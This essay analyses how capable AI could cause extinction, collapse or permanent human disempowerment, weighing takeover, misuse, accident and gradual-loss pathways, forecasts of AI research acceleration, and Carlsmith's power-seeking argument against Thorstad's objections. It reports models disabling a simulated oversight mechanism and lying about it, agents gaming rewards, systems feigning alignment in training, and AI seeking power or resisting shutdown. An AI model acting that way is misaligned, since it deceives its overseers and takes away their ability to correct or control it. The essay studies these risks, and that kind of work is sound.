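# How Capable AI Systems Could Lead to Civilisational Failure: The Causal Steps and Their Premises

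## What counts as civilisational failure and what an argument for it must show

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to do work for which people use their intelligence, such as writing software, planning an experiment or carrying on a conversation. Some researchers believe that more capable AI systems could cause human extinction, permanently destroy civilisation, or leave people with no real influence over their own future. This worry predates AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* when he wrote about machines taking control. Two other early figures in computing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, raised similar concerns.

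Many people find arguments that AI could cause civilisational failure fanciful. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on a risk council of the AI company OpenAI, called them "sci-fi". The same article quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the rival company Anthropic over safety, as saying that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complained that writers on the subject rarely set out, step by step, how today's systems could come to threaten everyone. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote out scenarios mainly to answer the question "but how?". Any answer has to begin by defining the outcome, because steps that would be enough to cause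 a terrible disaster may be nowhere near enough to end human civilisation.

### Three endpoints

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes, events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) keeps extinction and collapse but replaces dystopia with a loss of influence. "Civilisational failure" is an umbrella term for extinction, collapse and loss of influence.

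Human extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* are alive. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but have permanently lost the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people are healthy and prosperous. These endpoints can overlap, and one need not lead to another. For example, extinction could happen without an earlier collapse.

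A catastrophe, by contrast, is a global disaster from which recovery may still be possible. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the term has no single crisp definition, and writers set different minimum thresholds for it. Chin's is several million deaths, or severe disruption to the social and political order worldwide. The upper limit, permanence, matters more here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The loss can amount to permanent disempowerment only if control is impossible to regain; otherwise it is a catastrophe.

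### Four hard cases

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would be a catastrophe by any threshold, but it would reach none of the three endpoints. More than seven billion people would still be alive, spread over places with very different exposure. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best withstand global disasters, found that isolation and self-sufficiency in food help against many of them, though nowhere on Earth is resilient to every kind. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even billions of deaths would fall short of extinction. To argue that the pandemic would lead to civilisational failure, someone would have to identify a further mechanism that kills the survivors or stops them from ever rebuilding.

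A month-long worldwide network outage would stop payments, deliveries and much hospital work, and could well count as a catastrophe. If an AI system caused it and nobody could stop that system for the whole month, people would have lost control temporarily, which is not disempowerment. The outage matters to the larger argument only if something breaks during the month that nobody can repair afterwards.

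A collapse from which civilisation recovers after five centuries is still a recoverable catastrophe under the definition above, which does not require recovery to be quick or to bring back present institutions or technologies. A historian living 200 years into the collapse might reasonably expect no recovery, but failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define such events by what in fact follows or by the prospects at the time. Judged by its prospects, this collapse might have counted as existential when it happened, even though civilisation later recovered. For a causal argument, the actual outcome is the better test, because a low estimated chance of recovery describes someone's uncertainty and is not an event that an AI system could bring about. The classification does not rank events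 by suffering, since five centuries of ruin may be far worse to live through than some permanent losses.

The sources disagree about the last case, a rich, comfortable humanity with no say over its future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. People in this example choose their meals, friends and pastimes but cannot set or change the goals of their civilisation. If they can never regain that ability, they meet the definition of permanent disempowerment. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) counts extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of personal autonomy as failures to survive, but not a "mere loss of control" in which AI systems hold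 political power and leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. It would therefore exclude some versions of this case. Ord's category of dystopia would not clearly include the case either, since he reserves it for worlds with little or no value.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, handles the problem with a separate premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects AI systems to make good use of the future could reject that premise while accepting all the earlier ones. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that people did not choose, and he allows that knowingly sharing power with AI agents might be right. So the definition can settle whether humanity has lost its influence, but how bad that would be depends on values. The definition also does not address how influence is distributed among people. If a small group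 kept all the influence and used AI systems to enforce it, most of humanity would be as powerless as in the comfortable case, though humans would still be in charge.

### Why capability alone is not a cause

"More capable AI means more danger" may be true as a rough tendency, but as an argument it leaves out the steps between capability and harm. A system may be superb at mathematics and have little effect beyond the people using it, while a narrow system with authority over a critical service may do great harm.

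An argument for civilisational failure must also explain how an AI system's capability leads to action. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal. For example, a program acts as an agent when it searches a company's code for a fault, tries a repair, reads the test results and tries again, but not when it only answers a question. An agent may be misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. This can happen without malice or consciousness, for instance when an instruction leaves out something important. People guard against misalignment through oversight, which means evaluating, monitoring, correcting and shutting down AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists sufficient capability as only one of three conditions for loss of control. The other two are a propensity to use that capability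 harmfully and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation between ability and restraint as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt what those systems do. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens, but this does not establish danger, because safeguards may have started with a wide margin. Even a constant gap may be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that the slogan leaves out control, and that better AI may also raise C_control by improving evaluation and defence.

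### From hazard to permanent endpoint

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a general chain of seven stages for failures that come about through a disaster. For each stage, the table gives an example of what would have to be true for it to happen and an example of what might prevent it.

| Stage | What would have to be true | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI system behaves dangerously, or people put one to harmful use | Testing, and a decision not to deploy |
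| Real-world effects | Its outputs reach machines, money or people who act on them | Narrow permissions and limited access |
| Spread | Other services or regions depend on whatever has failed | Alternative suppliers, isolated networks |
| Failed intervention | People notice too late or cannot stop the process | Monitoring, automatic limits, rehearsed shutdown |
| Catastrophe | The harm reaches global scale | Regions that can manage without outside supplies |
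| Failed recovery | Survivors cannot preserve or restore what they need | Surviving skills, records and institutions |
| Permanent endpoint | No realistic way back remains | Nothing: this is the outcome |

The middle column lists premises, the claims that must be true for a step to occur. The right column lists barriers, meaning anything that can stop a pathway at a given step, such as a technical limit, a law or a store of seed. Real events would be less orderly than the table. Several stages may happen at once, a pathway may start partway through the chain, and extinction could occur during the catastrophe instead of after a failed recovery.

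Each row needs its own evidence, because evidence for one row does little to support the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. These tests are good evidence that a hazard can arise and that a monitor can fail under such conditions, but they are no evidence that the resulting harm would spread between countries or that survivors could not rebuild. The same applies lower down the table. Nuclear war or a pandemic could clearly be catastrophic, but the review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it remains unclear whether either could plausibly cause extinction.

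Reassuring evidence is just as narrow. ABC News reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, found that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. The finding covers one barrier on one route to civilisational failure, and the researchers added that it could change if AI models became part of the decision-making chain.

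Not every barrier has to hold. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, groups barriers into three layers: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and resilience that keeps some people alive even then. Extinction is most likely where all three are weak. Cappelen and colleagues compare the barriers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which a threat gets through only if the holes line up. Several barriers may fail together because of a common cause, a single underlying condition that affects them all. For example, monitoring, emergency coordination and repair may all rely on one communications network, and losing it would disable all three. We therefore cannot simply multiply the barriers' separate chances of failure as if they were independent.

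### A different chain for gradual disempowerment

People can lose influence without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a shorter sequence: people transfer consequential authority to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each transfer may be sensible, since the system may be faster or more reliable than the official or manager it replaces. This sequence does not require spread or failed emergency response, which are central to the table.

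An argument for gradual disempowerment has to show that people are losing the right to overrule AI systems, the skill to replace them and the institutions that could change the arrangement, and then explain why nobody could restore these. Heavy use of AI is not enough evidence, because people who delegate a task may keep all three. Proof that AI could help make a dangerous pathogen, or that power grids fail in cascades, is irrelevant to this argument. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a similar distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks.

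### Four pathways and the premises they share

A pathway is a sequence of causal steps from some use or behaviour of AI systems to a civilisational failure. Four pathways cover most of the debate.

- Takeover by misaligned systems: agents with goals that nobody intended acquire power and keep people from taking it back.
- Deliberate misuse: people use AI to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon. The system may do exactly what its user wants.
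- Accidents that spread: an error passes through closely connected systems before anyone can contain it. Nobody, human or machine, need be aiming at harm.
- Gradual loss of human influence: people and institutions hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

Critch and Tsimerman divide the subject differently. They consider only cases in which all or almost all humans die, and classify them by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. The boundaries between categories are partly a matter of convenience, and actual events could cross them, as when a criminal releases an agent that then escapes its owner's control.

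This division shows which pathways an objection affects. Carlsmith's argument, for example, has six premises: (1) powerful planning systems become feasible; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) safe ones are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways; (5) this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone; and (6) such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. If the fourth premise is false, the whole argument fails. But only the takeover pathway depends on that premise, because terrorism, cascading accidents and a slow surrender of authority do not require an AI system that seeks power.

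Every pathway requires AI systems to gain real influence over things that matter, whether through their own actions, their users or delegated authority. Each also requires the relevant barriers to fail and the loss to be permanent. An objection to any of these premises can therefore count against every pathway, though permanence takes different forms. Food stocks and seed banks may help survivors rebuild after a disaster, but they would not give a comfortable but powerless population back its say in decisions. Not every pathway requires AI that is superhuman across the board. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose varying degrees of control to systems far below that level, but their argument does not show that such systems could make the loss permanent, which is a much stronger claim.

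The structure also affects who has to prove what. Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity survives, while Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone alleging an existential danger to account for each step and for its permanence. These demands apply to different claims. Someone who says that AI will probably end civilisation must give at least one complete chain, whereas someone who says that the danger is negligible must find a reliable barrier on every pathway. Critch and Tsimerman make the same point about their own list, noting that survival depends on preventing every pathway on it.

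## Whether AI systems will become capable enough, and how fast

Every pathway depends on the premise that people will build AI systems capable enough to bring it about with the tools, money and human help available to those systems. The capability needed varies greatly between pathways.

Misuse requires the least capability from an AI system. An attacker already has a goal, some money and the ability to act physically, so the system need only supply what is missing, such as expert advice. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. An accident that spreads may not require outstanding ability. Operators have to trust a system enough to connect it to something vital, and it then has to fail. Gradual loss of influence requires a broad range of abilities, because institutions will keep handing over decisions only if AI systems can do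 the work of managers, officials and advisers well and cheaply.

Takeover is more demanding than misuse because the system has human opponents and may have no human accomplices. Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence among the conditions for takeover. A misaligned agent would have to plan over long periods, find its own money and machines, survive attempts to shut it down and anticipate how governments would respond. A chatbot that advises a terrorist needs none of these abilities. Evidence that AI can help an attacker is therefore weak evidence that it could take over, and a system that is unable to take over might still help an attacker.

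### Two routes to sufficient capability

AI systems could become powerful enough to threaten humanity by being much more intelligent than people, or by being about as intelligent and extremely numerous. Cappelen and colleagues call these routes "superintelligence" and "supernumerosity".

Some philosophers doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, because abilities such as learning, reasoning and creativity may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have far more of than a person. Cappelen and colleagues answer with Nick Bostrom's example of a mind that has ordinary human thoughts but runs a trillion times faster, which would be superintelligent in a clear sense.

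Supernumerosity, the risk from very large numbers of AI systems, does not require any single system to be cleverer than a capable person. Training a model is expensive, but once it exists, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level systems controlling weapons and large parts of the economy, and argue that strategic competition between them and humans could end in humanity's destruction.

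A permanent plateau in AI research would close both routes. People who expect one have argued that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text for training. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles might hold for decades, but that they are asking whether humanity will survive for thousands of years. The planning argument also looks weaker than it did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to work autonomously for longer periods, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that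 matter for AI research and development (R&D). They found that these abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### How AI could speed up its own development

If AI can do AI research, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable models. The loop can be weak at any stage.

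A toy equation shows what is at stake. Let A be the level of AI capability, and suppose that AI does the research:

dA/dt = k·Aᵖ

The constant k sets the overall pace, and p describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If p is below 1, AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A mathematically becomes infinite at a finite time. No real system could do that, but it could improve enormously before it reached a limit. Disagreement about an "intelligence explosion" is largely about whether p is above 1, and how long it would stay there.

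Several things could keep p low. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers, human or artificial, does not add computing power. Ideas may also become harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that a system could improve itself forever without getting far. If its first improvement adds half of its original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence approaches 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 times the original level. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that checking whether a new version is better takes increasing resources, and that a large gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next arrive sooner.

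### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, staffing and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

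The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the tests, and a lower figure of 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

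The index measures progress at one company on tasks that mostly have clear answers, so it may not reflect progress on messier work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore largely have to trust METR's view that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

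Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out step by step why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace to double the total. For example, if algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must now advance three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
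2. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments does not speed up, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to algorithms, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

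Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The agreement with the tenfold figure is suggestive, but that figure depends on a very simple model, and people sometimes misjudge their own productivity.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects was a delayed effect of the same training method. If so, progress sped up once and then held steady at the faster rate, which need not involve a feedback loop. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025 but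 thinks that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. The published data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Even if the loop has started, Anthropic's models are not necessarily dangerous yet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

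### Forecasts of very capable systems

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

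The group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| What the method projects forward | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The recent pace of progress, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Reports by staff of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing research speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
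| Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These results are less independent than they look, because most of the methods draw on data from a single company and the forecasters name METR's assessment as the largest influence on their change of mind. Their record is another reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%, and his version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that they now infer. Their forecasts can move by years in one season, and could presumably move back. So far in 2026, though, their errors have been in expecting progress to be too slow. In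 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had already brought forward their date for fully automated coding by more than a year because progress was faster than they expected.

Davidson thinks the evidence for early automation of AI research is strong, but the evidence that an explosion will follow is only moderate. He warns against treating early automation as proof of an explosion, which he says "could still go either way". Even without runaway growth, automated research would make progress much faster than it is today.

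### The case against an explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the most developed philosophical objection to the hypothesis that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that defenders of the hypothesis assume very fast growth without giving enough reason to expect it.

Thorstad criticises, among other things, Bostrom's use of "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. Bostrom inferred from past gains in hardware and software that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. If steady effort produces regular doublings, each further gain must be getting easier in proportion to the system's existing intelligence. If the system also contributes to the effort, growth becomes explosive. According to a summary of Thorstad's paper on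 the Effective Altruism Forum, he replies that hardware has improved far faster than the intelligence it has produced. Over fifty years, each gain in hardware has added less intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

The 2026 evidence weakens this case without refuting it. If METR is right, AI is adding research labour fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, at least for now. That would also count against the most extreme view of computing power as a bottleneck, which holds that more labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. But Davidson finds it more plausible that computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and nothing METR published tests that view. One year of doubled progress is also far less than growth of several orders of magnitude. Researchers may need larger training runs to discover some algorithms,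 in which case they would have to wait for the hardware.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey from July, collects further grounds for doubt. Models that train on their own output without an outside check get worse. The survey also found that existing systems lacked "research taste", the judgement to choose problems worth working on. That finding may be out of date, because the AI Futures Project's simulations now typically put AI's research taste in September 2026 level with a median human researcher's, though this is inferred from the pace of progress, not tested. The survey notes that none of the sceptical results limits what AI can achieve when people direct it, which is how the leading companies work.

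The pathways do not depend on the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad attacks, and supernumerosity does not require any intelligence explosion. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety within a short time.

### Intelligence, resources and power

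Another objection is that even if AI becomes very capable, this will not give it much power. Intelligence is the ability to work out what to do. Resources are what one needs to do it, such as money, energy, machines and other people's cooperation. Power is the ability to change the world, even against resistance. A brilliant strategist locked in a room, for example, can plan a campaign but has no army to carry it out.

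In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before they could benefit much from electric motors. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. Adoption, they argue, depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that any future AI system would compete with people using AI of their own, rather than with unaided humans, and that people would decide how much authority to give it.

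Some evidence from 2026 supports the view that AI will change the economy gradually. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents helped people produce more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up. If slow review can cancel out the gains in programming, where people have adopted AI unusually quickly, hospitals and power companies are unlikely to change suddenly.

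Slow adoption elsewhere does not prevent AI companies from using a new model in their own research before releasing it. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only if one counts unreleased models. The gap between AI companies and the rest of the economy could therefore widen, with a few companies using very capable systems while most of the world still uses AI for routine tasks.

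The strength of the objection depends on the pathway. It does little against misuse, since one group of attackers can adopt a tool without waiting for anyone else. It is stronger against accidents and gradual loss of influence, which both require people to give AI systems a role in important services or decisions, but slow adoption mainly delays these outcomes. Against takeover, it shows that a system would need some way to acquire resources as well as intelligence, but not that the system could not earn, steal or be given them. Measurements of research speed cannot settle whether it could.

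### What speed does to the barriers

Most barriers take time to build, so they fall further behind when AI progress speeds up. Suppose a government needs two years to write and enforce a rule about the latest AI systems. At the old pace of progress, the systems would be two years more advanced by the time the rule took effect. At ten times that pace, they would have advanced by what used to take twenty years. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

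Better AI can strengthen some barriers too, but others would fall further behind as research accelerated, because legislators have to agree, inspectors have to learn their trade, and builders have to put up vaccine factories. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, shares the fear of a rapid cycle of self-improvement. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he predicts that people will permanently lose control if they build superintelligence before they have better ways of aligning it. On that view, whether those methods come first matters more than the date superintelligence arrives, and people could fail to control a system after one year of preparation that they would be able to manage after ten.

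## Whether misaligned systems would seek power over people

A system could be capable of taking over and never try, so the takeover pathway needs an explanation of why a system that people built to be useful would work against them. In this debate, saying that a system has "goals" or "motives" means that it tends to choose actions that lead to certain outcomes, and finds other actions when something gets in the way. It does not imply feelings or consciousness. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown as a means to some other goal.

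### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith limits his argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. Their models also represent, with reasonable accuracy, what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His premises are that, by 2070:

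1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs that lead them to seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
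5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones hold. The fourth, for example, assumes that companies have strong reasons to deploy APS systems and that safe ones are much harder to build. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

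Premises 3 and 4 are about motives. Premise 3 is that, even if safe systems are possible, developers will find it much easier to build a system that impresses in tests than one that would behave acceptably in every situation it meets. Premise 4 is that some deployed systems will meet situations in which they behave unacceptably.

Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI trader that loses money because it misjudged a share price has made a mistake, like an employee who gives a bad presentation. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company.

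Much misaligned behaviour involves no attempt to gain power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and supplies only town A during certain storms, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This could do serious harm, but it does not threaten humanity's future. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take the grid away from it.

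### How training can produce unintended goals

Modern AI systems acquire most of their behaviour through training rather than from rules written by developers. In a common form of training, the system attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system can acquire an unintended goal because the score measures the wrong thing, or because the system learns the wrong lesson from a correct score.

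Researchers call the first problem reward misspecification. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. Programmers can easily correct such a mistake if they notice it, but they may not. Carlsmith mentions a system trained to grasp objects using human ratings of its attempts. It learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the rater to be grasping the object. Ratings are a good guide only when the rater can tell what the system is doing, which becomes harder as systems find solutions that people would not have thought of. Developers cannot simply remove the ability to find such solutions, because it is much of what makes advanced AI useful.

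The second problem, goal misgeneralisation, can arise even when the reward is correct. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced desires for things like sex and status, which people today often pursue while using contraception.

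Carlsmith gives several reasons why training might produce the wrong goal. A substitute goal may be simpler to learn than the intended one, or may bring faster feedback. A system that understands its situation might also perform well in training only because good performance leads to deployment and more influence, and in training it would behave just like a system with the intended goal. Carlsmith also allows for a more hopeful outcome, in which the best performers are the systems that care about what their developers are scoring. He considers it an open empirical question how often goals will go wrong.

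Thorstad doubts that examples from simple agents are much evidence about far more capable ones. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to give anyone tumours and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a system trained on vast amounts of human writing is unlikely to misread an instruction so badly.

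Carlsmith anticipated part of this reply. He expects advanced systems to understand what people want, because that understanding makes them more capable. He thinks the difficulty is making them pursue those aims for their own sake. If researchers trained agents to obtain bananas in a world full of people, the agents might learn to predict human wishes very accurately and still care only about bananas. Thorstad's conversation is good evidence that language models do not take instructions absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence about what they would do during a long task, because the model was only describing how it would act.

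Thorstad's other objection is that misalignment can be too slight to matter. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for concern. The takeover pathway requires training to produce systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that value something else so much that it outweighs disempowerment. None of the known examples of bad rewards or misgeneralised goals comes close to that. They show that developers can fail to instil the goal they intended, but not how far from it a highly capable system would end up.

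Premise 3 also depends on how easily developers could avoid these problems. They could build systems with short-term goals, which have less to gain from deceiving people or gathering resources. They could also build narrow specialists. A system skilled at cancer research but poor at hacking and persuasion would be much less dangerous, and could be just as useful for curing cancer. Carlsmith thinks both approaches would help, but expects commercial pressure against them, because people want to automate long projects such as running a company, and a general system can adapt when the work changes. He adds that it is usually easier to make a technology work than to make it work safely, as with aeroplanes and email programs. People have still made flying very safe, but he expects more trouble with AI because developers can build systems without understanding how they work, and may be unable to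 follow the reasoning of a planner much more capable than themselves.

### Instrumental convergence

If training produces systems with unintended goals, those goals might concern anything, so it is not obvious why they would lead to conflict with humanity. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. Carlsmith takes a list of such means from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to save whales would both do better with more money, and neither could pursue its goal after someone switched it off.

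Carlsmith gives a simple example of this. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team any direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with blocks. When the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, the hiders began to take the ramp into the room first and lock it in place. The agents learned to control the objects because doing so helped them earn reward. However, the researchers had not tried to discourage this behaviour, whereas developers of real systems presumably would.

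Thorstad argues that the thesis conflates three claims of very different strength. The table pairs each with the corresponding claim about people and money.

| Thorstad's name for the claim | What it says about AI agents | A parallel with money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals | Money would help most people with their plans |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power | Most people work for pay |
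| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would seek total control of the world's wealth |

The takeover argument needs the strongest claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the weakest. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may reject a very useful means to some of them if using it would sacrifice all the others.

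Carlsmith considers a similar objection, that many people do not seem to seek power at all. He replies that their restraint depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor and the effort is enormous, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. AI systems that could gain power as easily might take it too. Thorstad would answer that crossing the street harms no one, and that most people would find world domination unappealing even if it were easy.

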